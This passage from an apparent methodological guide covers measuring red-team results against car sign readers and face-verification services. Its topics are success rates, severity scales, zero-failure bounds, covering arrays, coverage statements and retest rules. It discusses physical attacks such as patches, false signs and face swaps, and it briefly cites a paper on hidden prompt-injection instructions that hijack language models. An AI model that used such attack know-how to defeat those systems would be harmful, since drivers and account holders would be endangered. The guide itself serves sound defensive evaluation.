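SysHA and SysAA are the system-level success rates of hiding and appearing attacks, and f<sub>i</sub> is the share of frames in range i in which the attack succeeds. If both attacks have the same f<sub>i</sub> in each range, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, because a hiding attack must succeed in every range and an appearing attack in only one.

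If an attack never works in the first of an approach's two segments and always works in the second, its average per-frame success rate is 50 per cent. A hiding attack would succeed 0 × 1 = 0 per cent of the time, because the car memorises the sign in the first segment. A false-sign attack would succeed 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 1) = 100 per cent of the time.

The system-level formulas can change which attack ranks higher. When built and tested on the same model, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in 87.1 per cent of frames, about three times the rate of its appearing attack. At system level, the hiding attack scored 45.1 per cent and the appearing attack 87.6 per cent.

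### A published attack worked through

RP₂ hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in an average of 56.8 per cent of frames. Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper gives identical rates for this attack, presumably from the same recordings, and also gives rates for an unaltered sign:

| Distance | Frames missed, unaltered sign | Frames missed, RP₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
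| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 49.6% | 56.8% |

The attack gain per frame is therefore only about 7 points. Beyond 20 metres, this old detector never found the unaltered sign, so the attack could not lower the detection rate there.

At 25 mph, or 11.18 metres a second, with a memory time of one second, the exponent is 30 ÷ (6 × 11.18 × 1) = 0.447. The system-level rate is:

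(0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 × 0.999 × 1.000)<sup>0.447</sup> = 0.0065<sup>0.447</sup> ≈ 0.105

That is 10.5 per cent. The same calculation gives zero for the unaltered sign, because the detector picked it up in every frame within 10 metres, so the system-level gain is also 10.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report 6.6 per cent, averaged over three speeds and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

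The rate depends heavily on the memory time, which nobody has measured precisely. It falls to about 1 per cent with half a second at 25 mph and rises to about 20 per cent with one second at 35 mph. One second was enough for three cars in the experiment, which didn't include shorter times. A team can find the limit for its own car by showing the sign for a tenth of a second, then a fifth, and so on.

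A slower car has more chances to detect the sign. It takes about 13 one-second segments to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but fewer than three at 25 mph. An attack that succeeds in 90 per cent of segments would hide the sign throughout 24 per cent of passes at the lower speed and 75 per cent at the higher. The rooftop tests may therefore have understated how well hiding attacks work at ordinary speeds.

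### Whether the segments are independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. But the same patch, model and sunlight are present throughout an approach. A badly printed patch therefore affects every segment, unlike sensor noise, which changes from frame to frame.

Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of working in each of five segments. If the segments are independent, a hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds on 33 per cent of passes, and a false sign, which must work in only one, succeeds on almost 100 per cent. If the attack either works for the whole approach or not at all, both succeed on 80 per cent. Assuming independence therefore makes hiding look harder than it may be and false signs look easier. The commercial results are compatible with strong dependence, since every combination succeeded either three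 times or not at all.

Measuring each segment more accurately doesn't solve this problem. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examined an estimator that had the correct probability for each feature of a scene but treated the features as independent. When one hidden event caused several errors together, the set of possible scenes that the estimator had to allow for was up to 4.6 times the necessary size.

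The 2023 simulation has a similar weakness, because it dropped detections at random within each distance range. A tracker can easily bridge random gaps, so the simulation may have understated the effect of attacks that cause long gaps.

Counting complete passes is safer. If the team has the detector's output, it can also replay each recorded pass and check whether any unbroken run of detections was long enough to trigger the memory. This keeps the real order of the frames and does not assume independence.

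The team should add a detection deadline to the score. Under SysHA, an attack counts as failed if the car detects the stop sign 5 metres before the line, although a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. The deadline for a speed limit sign is later, because the car only has to display the limit when it passes the sign.

A car also has to detect a false sign early enough to act on it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to make posters that cars mistake for signs but most people don't. In a simulator, a car stopped for the new poster in all ten runs but never for three older designs. At least one older design fooled the detector only at short range, which left the car too little time to react. SysAA would have counted such a late detection as a success.

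In road tests of two commercial cars, the new posters succeeded on 97 per cent of passes, with ten passes for each scenario. The researchers moved the car away after each pass to clear its memory, and other teams testing such cars should do the same. At night, the false stop sign worked in 47.8 per cent of frames. The researchers infer from the memory effect that it would work every time at system level, but this claim is weaker because they tested the commercial cars only on a sunny afternoon.

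### Retries, reviewers and fallback routes

A face-verification encounter begins when someone first tries to get in and ends when they succeed or give up. Retries help an impostor, just as memory segments help a false sign, because one success is enough.

How much retries help an attacker depends on whether the attempts are independent. If a success rate of 5 per cent means that five impostors in every hundred always pass and the rest never do, retries add nothing. Only tests of complete sessions with real retries can show how much they help. Those tests should apply the owner's limit on attempts. For PINs that activate an authenticator, NIST allows at most ten consecutive failures before the user has to switch to a different authenticator. A face service with the same limit would give an impostor ten tries and then a second authenticator to attack.

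That second target may be weaker than the first. Besides the human reviewer who handles doubtful cases, many services offer rejected customers another route, such as a video call or a visit to a branch. The share of impostors who get in is:

entry rate = A + R × H + (1 − A − R) × F

A is the share the software accepts, R is the share it sends to a reviewer, H is the share of those the reviewer approves, and F is the share of rejected impostors who get in by another route.

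Suppose impostors using face swaps complete 200 sessions. The software accepts 4, refers 40 and rejects 156. The reviewer approves 10 of the 40, and 8 of the rejected impostors succeed through the video call. The software's own error rate is 2 per cent, but 22 impostors, or 11 per cent, now have an account. A better deepfake detector could prevent at most 4 of those 22 cases, unless it also sent fewer fakes to the reviewer.

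Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, and the team should mix the fakes with many genuine cases. If half the applicants are impostors, reviewers will become more suspicious than usual. The team should also send genuine users through the same routes to see what happens to those the software wrongly flags (an error that BPCER counts). They may still get an account after a long delay, or they may give up.

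### Severity

The consequences of a perception error can depend heavily on traffic conditions. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. On a motorway, this led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the gap shrank to under a metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent without the error. A score that counted only collisions would miss most of this increase.

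*Off the Rails* (2026) reports each type of harm separately. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two driving planners from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent and that of a third from 8.3 to 25 per cent. None of the three left the road or drove the wrong way. The owner therefore learns that the patch mainly threatens whatever is in front of the car. The evidence is thin, though. All these rates are multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may represent only two extra collisions in 12 scenes.

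Other parts of the car can prevent harm after the camera fails. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), an accident caused by a perception error also requires the driving software to mishandle the same hazard, which rarely happens by chance. An attacker doesn't rely on chance and can put the patch at the junction where the driving software is weakest. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the car's reaction affects what the camera sees next. On a closed track, the team can record the worst consequence of each pass on a simple scale:

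| Level | Sign reader | Face service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | Impostor rejected |
| 1 | Wrong or missing icon | Extra work for a reviewer |
| 2 | Unneeded braking, or speed above the limit | Account opened but frozen before any loss |
| 3 | Overrun stop line or near miss | Money or personal data lost |

The severity of a face attack also depends on what the attacker can do with the account. The same face swap might open an empty savings account at one bank and a line of credit at another.

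### Effort and the trouble with one score

Effort includes both preparing an attack and repeating it. The poster attack took 27 minutes to compute on one graphics processor, against 47 and 63 minutes for two older methods, but these differences hardly matter to an attacker who needs only one poster. The number of times a system encounters the attack matters more. If a sticker fools 2 per cent of cars and 5,000 cars pass the sign each day, it causes 100 failures a day with no further work by the attacker. An attacker using a face swap with the same success rate needs an average of 50 sessions per success, and the service may notice the failed attempts.

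Low success rates on a fixed set of attacks don't prove that a successful attack would take much effort. Bringer (2024) argued in *Brief comments on 63B-4*, a comment on NIST's draft guidelines, that the usual tests of presentation attack detection miss vulnerabilities in the best products, and that evaluators should actively look for them. A red team should therefore report how long it searched for attacks as well as how often its final attack worked.

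Combining frequency, severity and effort into one number, as DARPA's ARTE metric does with performance, time and cost, can give very different failures the same score. *AD²* (2026) rates cars under attack with a driving score based on how much of the route they complete and how many traffic violations they commit. Driving scores commonly multiply the percentage completed by a penalty factor. A car that stops safely halfway then scores 50 × 1.0 = 50, and one that finishes the route after a collision with a penalty factor of 0.5 also scores 100 × 0.5 = 50, even though the stop is an availability problem and the collision may have injured someone.

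An attack's success rate can fall even as the failures it causes become more dangerous. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B failed in 57.7 per cent of ordinary photographs and 35.4 per cent of street scenes. By that measure it looked safer on the street, but most of its failures there were misplaced boxes, the more dangerous kind. A box that lands on the patch is also usually smaller than the person, so software that estimates distance from size may place the person too far away.

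The team should give each attack its own row in the results, with separate columns for encounters, failures, gain over the blank patch, worst consequence and effort. These invented results show why:

| | Sticker on a speed-limit sign | Sticker on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 of 100 passes | 2 of 100 passes |
| Failures with a blank patch | 5 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Worst consequence | Missing icon (level 1) | Overrun stop line (level 3) |
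| Attack potential | 8 points | 13 points |

If the owner gives level 1 a weight of 1 and level 3 a weight of 20, both attacks score 40. If the owner lowers the level 3 weight to 10, the stop-sign attack scores half as much as the other, although nothing about the car has changed. The separate columns show the owner that defending against the first attack requires a more reliable sign reader, while defending against the second may require a braking system that doesn't depend on the camera alone.

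## Measuring how much of the possible test space was covered

Coverage is the share of all possible tests that a team has run. If a sign reader fails in 2 of 100 passes, its owner will want to know which situations those passes left out. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the usual aim as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody can measure that surface, so a team has to count something else, and the coverage percentage depends on what it counts.

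| What the team counts | Example for the face-verification service | Why the total is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Species tried, out of a list of known ones | Attackers invent new species |
| People | Demographic groups with at least one volunteer | Any group can be divided further |
| Conditions | Combinations of light, distance and phone | Light and distance vary continuously |
| System states | First attempt, retry, locked account, human review | Updates add new states |
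| Model behaviour | Neurons that at least one test activates | The threshold for "activated" is arbitrary |

A team that has tried six of the eight attack types on its list has covered 75 per cent of them. If somebody releases two new types of face swap the next day, coverage drops to 60 per cent, although neither the tests nor the service has changed.

### A grid with 7,776 combinations

The team testing the face service might choose these factors and levels:

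| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack species | 6: printed photograph, silicone mask, printed glasses, and a replay, face swap or reenactment on a tablet |
| Demographic cell | 12: two sexes, three age bands, two ranges of skin tone |
| Light | 4: bright office, dim room, window behind the person, coloured lamp |
| Distance | 3 |
| Angle | 3 |
| Phone | 3 |

The test space has 6 × 12 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 7,776 combinations. Trying each one once, at five minutes per trial, would take 81 eight-hour days, and a single trial would usually miss an attack that works one time in five.

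The team needs 299 trials without a success to show with 95 per cent confidence that the attack success rate in one combination is below 1 per cent. Doing this for every combination takes about 2.3 million trials, or 24,000 working days. The 95 per cent applies to each combination separately, so some of the 7,776 bounds could still be wrong. For 95 per cent confidence that all of them hold, a simple correction raises the requirement to 1,190 trials without a success per combination, or about 9.3 million in total.

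The total also depends on how the team defines the grid. A fourth phone would add 2,592 combinations, even if it had the same camera as one of the others. Injected video needs a much smaller grid, because the room's light and the distance to the phone don't affect it. Two injected species would add 2 × 12 × 3 = 72 combinations.

### The zero-failure bound

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each trial, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

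(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

With 299 clean trials, the exact bound p is 0.997 per cent, and with 298 it is just over 1 per cent. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. For ten clean trials, a NIST presentation on biometric tests (2015) gives an exact bound of 26 per cent and a rule-of-three estimate of 30 per cent.

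| Clean trials | Highest success rate consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |

None of the 900 attacks in iBeta's test of Sumsub succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 0.33 per cent on the success rate for that mixture of attacks. iBeta used three species, so the bound for each is about 1 per cent. If the 900 attacks were split evenly over ten species, the bound for each would be 3.3 per cent. In the commercial car trials, each combination had three runs, so a combination with no successes could still have a success rate of up to 63 per cent.

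Clean tests are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares pairs of possible failure rates in which one rate is half the other. After 520 clean trials, the odds favouring a 0.5 per cent rate over a 1 per cent rate rise almost 14-fold. The odds favouring 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent rise only 1.3-fold, because both rates would usually produce a clean result.

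### Clustered trials, restarts and adaptive attackers

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Red-team trials often break both assumptions.

If 20 volunteers make 15 attempts each without a success, the formula gives a bound of 1 per cent for the 300 trials. With the design effect from the earlier example, those trials are equivalent to about 58 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 5 per cent. If an attack always works for some people and never for others, the share of vulnerable people could be as high as 14 per cent, however many more attempts the same 20 volunteers make. For the same reason, 299 passes with one printed patch are weak evidence about the next print.

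Restarting the count also invalidates the bound. A supplier might respond to each failure with a small fix and begin counting again until it has 299 clean trials in a row. If the fixes do nothing and the true failure rate is still 1 per cent, the supplier will get its clean run after about 1,900 trials on average. A report should include every trial since the last change that affected the result, and describe the earlier ones.

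Adaptive attackers cause the most serious problem, because the bound applies only to the attacks that the team ran, in the proportions it ran them. An attacker who finds that replays fail will switch to masks, and one who finds a promising colour of light will keep adjusting it.

Remaining risk is also harder to estimate when a team learns from its own trials. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines this problem in fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Some fuzzers use earlier results to choose later inputs, so the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Standard estimates ignore this increase and substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. A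 red team can avoid part of this problem by freezing an attack and running new trials, but the resulting bound covers only the frozen attack.

### Covering arrays

Instead of testing every full combination, a team can make sure that every combination of two factors' levels appears at least once. t-way coverage is the share of all combinations of values of any t factors that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests that brings this share to 100 per cent. This one covers all pairs for three factors with two levels each:

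| Run | Attack | Light | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face swap | Bright | A |
| 2 | Face swap | Dim | B |
| 3 | Replay | Bright | B |
| 4 | Replay | Dim | A |

These runs test each attack with each kind of light and each phone, and each phone with each kind of light, without covering all eight combinations in the full grid. The reduction in runs grows with the number of factors and levels. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four software settings and 34 valid combinations, in which nine tests cover every valid pair.

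The face service's grid contains 369 pairs. Covering them takes at least 72 runs, because each of the 6 × 12 pairings of species and demographic cell needs its own run. Covering the 2,205 triples takes at least 6 × 12 × 4 = 288 runs, one for each combination of species, demographic cell and light. If 288 runs were chosen at random, they would miss about 106 of these combinations on average.

If a full array is impractical, NIST's *Autonomous Systems* page suggests measuring which combinations existing tests already cover. NIST's software measures this coverage and identifies the missing combinations. In NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, NIST and Virginia Tech describe a second tool, the Coverage of Data Explorer, which applies the same idea to the data behind a machine-learning system. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues,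 defines a combinatorial measure for comparing two data sets. A red team with access to the training data could use such a comparison to look for combinations the model never saw, such as older faces in dim light, and test those first.

### What pairwise tests miss

In the small array above, the team never tries a face swap in dim light on phone A. If the service fails only when all three occur together, the team will see no failures in any run. A 72-run array for the large grid includes at most a quarter of the combinations of species, demographic cell and light.

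Studies cited by Qin and colleagues found that testing all pairs of factor values could detect over 70 per cent of faults in several software projects, and testing all triples about 90 per cent. Nearly all faults involved no more than six factors. Driving can also produce rare combinations. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

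The software percentages probably don't apply to attacks on a vision system. A conventional fault usually appears every time the settings that trigger it are combined, so one test reveals it. If an attack works 20 per cent of the time in a given combination, one run will usually miss it, and the team needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Repeating a 72-run array 14 times takes 1,008 runs.

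The choice of test values can also hide a failure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers have to divide continuous factors into a finite number of values. If they choose distances of 30, 60 and 90 centimetres, the array can reach 100 per cent coverage and still miss an attack that works only at 45 centimetres.

Despite these gaps, combination coverage is a useful guide for finding faults. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 sets of tests for open-source software and found that the share of value combinations in a set predicted its ability to detect faults. But combination coverage is a poor guide to how often a system fails. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tested an object detector with sets that covered all combinations of two, three and four parameters. None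 of these sets reproduced the detector's known quality, because such sets include rare and common situations in artificial proportions.

### Weighting by exposure

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a simple example to show how much those proportions matter. A model recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the cat and dog results by the real proportions.

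The same weights can describe how much of an operational design domain the team has tested. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure the share of real use that falls in conditions with too few examples. In this invented case for the sign reader, the team wants at least ten passes in each condition:

| Condition | Share of driving | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 200 |
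| Wet, day | 15% | 30 |
| Dry, night | 18% | 25 |
| Wet, night | 5% | 4 |
| Fog | 2% | 0 |

Wet nights and fog, which make up 7 per cent of driving, are under-tested. The team could give those conditions extra weight if a missed sign is more dangerous in them.

A coverage percentage depends on how finely the team divides the conditions, so it means little without the list of categories used. Pal and colleagues studied data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 states, and the share of use in states with too few examples rose. With even finer divisions, about 95 per cent of real use fell in states with fewer than five examples.

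Weighting test results by how often each condition occurs suits accidents better than attacks. If a patch works 90 per cent of the time in low sun, which makes up 2 per cent of driving, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise, its weighted success rate is 2.8 per cent. An attacker who can choose the conditions will succeed 90 per cent of the time, so the owner needs that figure too.

### Neuron coverage

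Some researchers measure coverage by what happens inside the model rather than by its inputs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. It resembles code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because nearly every image executes the same lines.

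The threshold has a large effect on neuron coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage helps find failures. They added a term to two standard attack methods to push the altered images to activate more neurons, then generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight models, including two that steer a car. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the success of the attacks in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

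*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found weak negative correlations between neuron coverage and one measure of a model's resistance to attack. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), earlier methods that raised coverage found faults probably because they were also searching for adversarial inputs.

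Newer measures have not solved the problem. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined one that uses the variance of neurons' outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests. The measure's inventors avoided such drops by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4 per cent.

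Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when testers add a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. Once testers have fixed their factors and levels, t-way coverage meets all three requirements.

Neuron coverage may still help a team with white-box access to check whether its images are varied. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such measures on language models. The measures reflected the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups. However, inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than random noise did, so a red team shouldn't use neuron coverage to decide when to stop testing.

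### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species a survey missed. *STADS* (2018) applied them to software testing by treating each kind of error as a species. The simplest method is a discovery curve, which plots the number of different kinds of failure found so far against the number of trials. When the curve flattens, the current method is finding few new kinds of failure. The team may have found most of them, or it may have run out of ideas. If the curve jumps when a new tester joins, the team had more likely run out of ideas.

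The Good–Turing estimate puts a number on the curve's current slope:

chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ trials

If 200 trials reveal nine kinds of failure and four of them appeared only once, the estimate is 4 ÷ 200 = 2 per cent. The team's definitions affect the result, just as they affect the share of under-tested conditions. If the team counts the same failure on three phones as three kinds, 12 kinds might have appeared only once, and the estimate would rise to 6 per cent.

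A team that has seen no failures gets an estimate of zero for the chance of a failure, which is useless. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes counting new kinds of behaviour instead. For the face service, a kind of behaviour could be a combination of results from its four checks, as recorded in the server's log. A first failure would itself be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a failure.

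Testers often check the estimated chance of finding an unseen kind of failure after every session and stop once it is low enough, which makes them more likely to stop on an estimate that is low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it. With their settings, the chance that the bound ever falls below the true value is at most 5 per cent. They tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents with 538 kinds of failure, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10 per cent. A camera system with fewer kinds of failure might need fewer trials, but probably still too many for most physical tests.

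The method also lets the team oversample some conditions if it knows by how much. If half the trials take place at night but only 10 per cent of real use does, each new failure at night counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 of a failure. But the team needs to know how often each kind of input will occur after release, and nobody knows that for an attack species that doesn't exist yet.

Comparing the findings of two independent teams gives another estimate. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the second team has found half of the first team's list. If it has also found half of all weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 different ones between them, so about four remain. Two teams that use the same tools and read the same papers will overlap more, which makes the estimated total too low.

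Even automated searches can differ in what they find. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports an experiment in which software looked for attacks on an AI agent. One 180-second search with every improvement switched on found five real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler 60-second searches found only three attacks in total, but these included a second type. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that a team should try a different search method before concluding that no attacks remain.

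### Adaptive search or even coverage

If tests are spread evenly across the test space, most of them fall in areas an attacker would never try. A search concentrates on areas where the model seems likely to fail, as an attacker does. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a comparison in which a coverage-driven method was less effective than one that followed the model's gradients, which show how to change an image to make an error more likely.

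A failed search can also be strong evidence of security. In Kaur's example, a search would break 90 per cent of vulnerable systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so a single failure raises the odds that the system is acceptable ninefold. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list of tests could take about 4,400 trials if the failures are rare. But a search that breaks acceptable systems as often as vulnerable ones provides no evidence when it fails. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a real team has to estimate its own. One way is to run the same search on an old version of the system with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure on the new version is only weak evidence of security.

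Search can miss faults because it needs feedback that shows whether an attempt came close. The face service's internal scores can provide this, but the team learns very little from a dashboard that either shows a speed limit or doesn't. Search also tends to stay near its first success. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues on automated driving, in which tests that covered all triples found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Search-based and random tests did not do so in every experiment.

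A narrow set of attacks can even mislead the people who repair the system. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on hidden instructions that hijack language models, describes developers who trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The paper recommends reporting the range of attack techniques beside the success rate. This advice also makes sense for patches and face swaps, although the figures come from text.

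The best plan is to use both methods, with even coverage first because it shows where to search. No formula gives the right split, but 900 sessions for the face service might be divided like this:

| Stage | Sessions | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage | 288 | Runs four different 72-run arrays, each with 12 new volunteers |
| Search | 312 | Improves the most promising attacks, and also starts from a few places where nothing worked |
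| Fresh trials | 300 | Freezes the best attack and scores it with its control |

In each array, a new volunteer from each demographic cell tries every species once, so no cell depends on one person. The four arrays therefore involve 48 people and give 48 attempts per species. If all 48 fail, the bound for that species is about 6 per cent.

The team should change the split as results arrive. If the even tests keep revealing new kinds of failure, the team should give them more sessions. If they reveal none, most of the remaining time should go to search. If the team can do much of the search offline, it has more sessions left for the other two stages.

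### The coverage statement

A coverage statement lets a reader see what lies behind the headline result. This example uses invented figures for the face service:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | App version 5.2 with the live models and thresholds of 3 March |
| Attacks | Six species shown to the camera; tool versions in the appendix |
| People | 48 adults, four in each of 12 demographic cells |
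| Conditions | Four kinds of light, three distances, three angles, three phones |
| Combinations | All 369 pairs; 2,094 of 2,205 triples (95%); 288 of 7,776 full combinations (3.7%) |
| Search | Two people, three weeks, 312 sessions, no access to the weights; last new kind of failure in session 270 |
| Best attack | Face swap in a dim room: 9 successes in 150 fresh sessions, against 0 in 150 with the impostor's own face |
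| Excluded | Injected video (separate test); morphs (no access to the document check); people who cannot turn their head (none recruited); direct sunlight (no outdoor site) |
| Valid until | The next change on the retest list, or 12 months |

Each exclusion needs a stated reason so that the owner can decide what to do next. Testing a missing site requires more budget, but a group the team failed to recruit may include customers who already have trouble with the service.

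The statement should also give the counts for each cell of the most important pairs of factors. These are successes out of attempts in the 288 even-coverage sessions:

| | Bright office | Dim room | Window behind | Coloured lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 | 1/12 |
| Replay | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 |
| Face swap | 0/12 | 2/12 | 0/12 | 1/12 |
| Reenactment | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 |
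| Silicone mask | 0/12 | 1/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 |
| Printed glasses | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 | 0/12 |

The overall success rate is 5 in 288, or 1.7 per cent, but even a cell with no successes is consistent with a rate of up to 22 per cent. If the team skipped a cell, it should write "not run" rather than leave a blank that readers could take for a zero.

### What triggers a retest

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the target. The owner and the team should agree in advance which changes count and how much testing each one requires:

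| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model, threshold or image processing | The best known attacks, a new search and one 72-run array |
| New phone | Every pair that includes the phone: 28 pairs in at least 12 runs |
| New attack species | Every pair that includes the species: 25 pairs in at least 12 runs, then a search |
| New group of customers or new use | Volunteers from that group, or the new conditions, with every species |
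| Repair of a reported weakness | The original attack and a version that the team has optimised against the repair |
| No change for 12 months | A search with current tools |

Twelve runs on a new phone restore pairwise coverage to 100 per cent, but each older phone has had 96 even-coverage runs. If all 12 runs are clean, the upper bound on the new phone's failure rate is 22 per cent, so the owner may want more runs before customers start using it.
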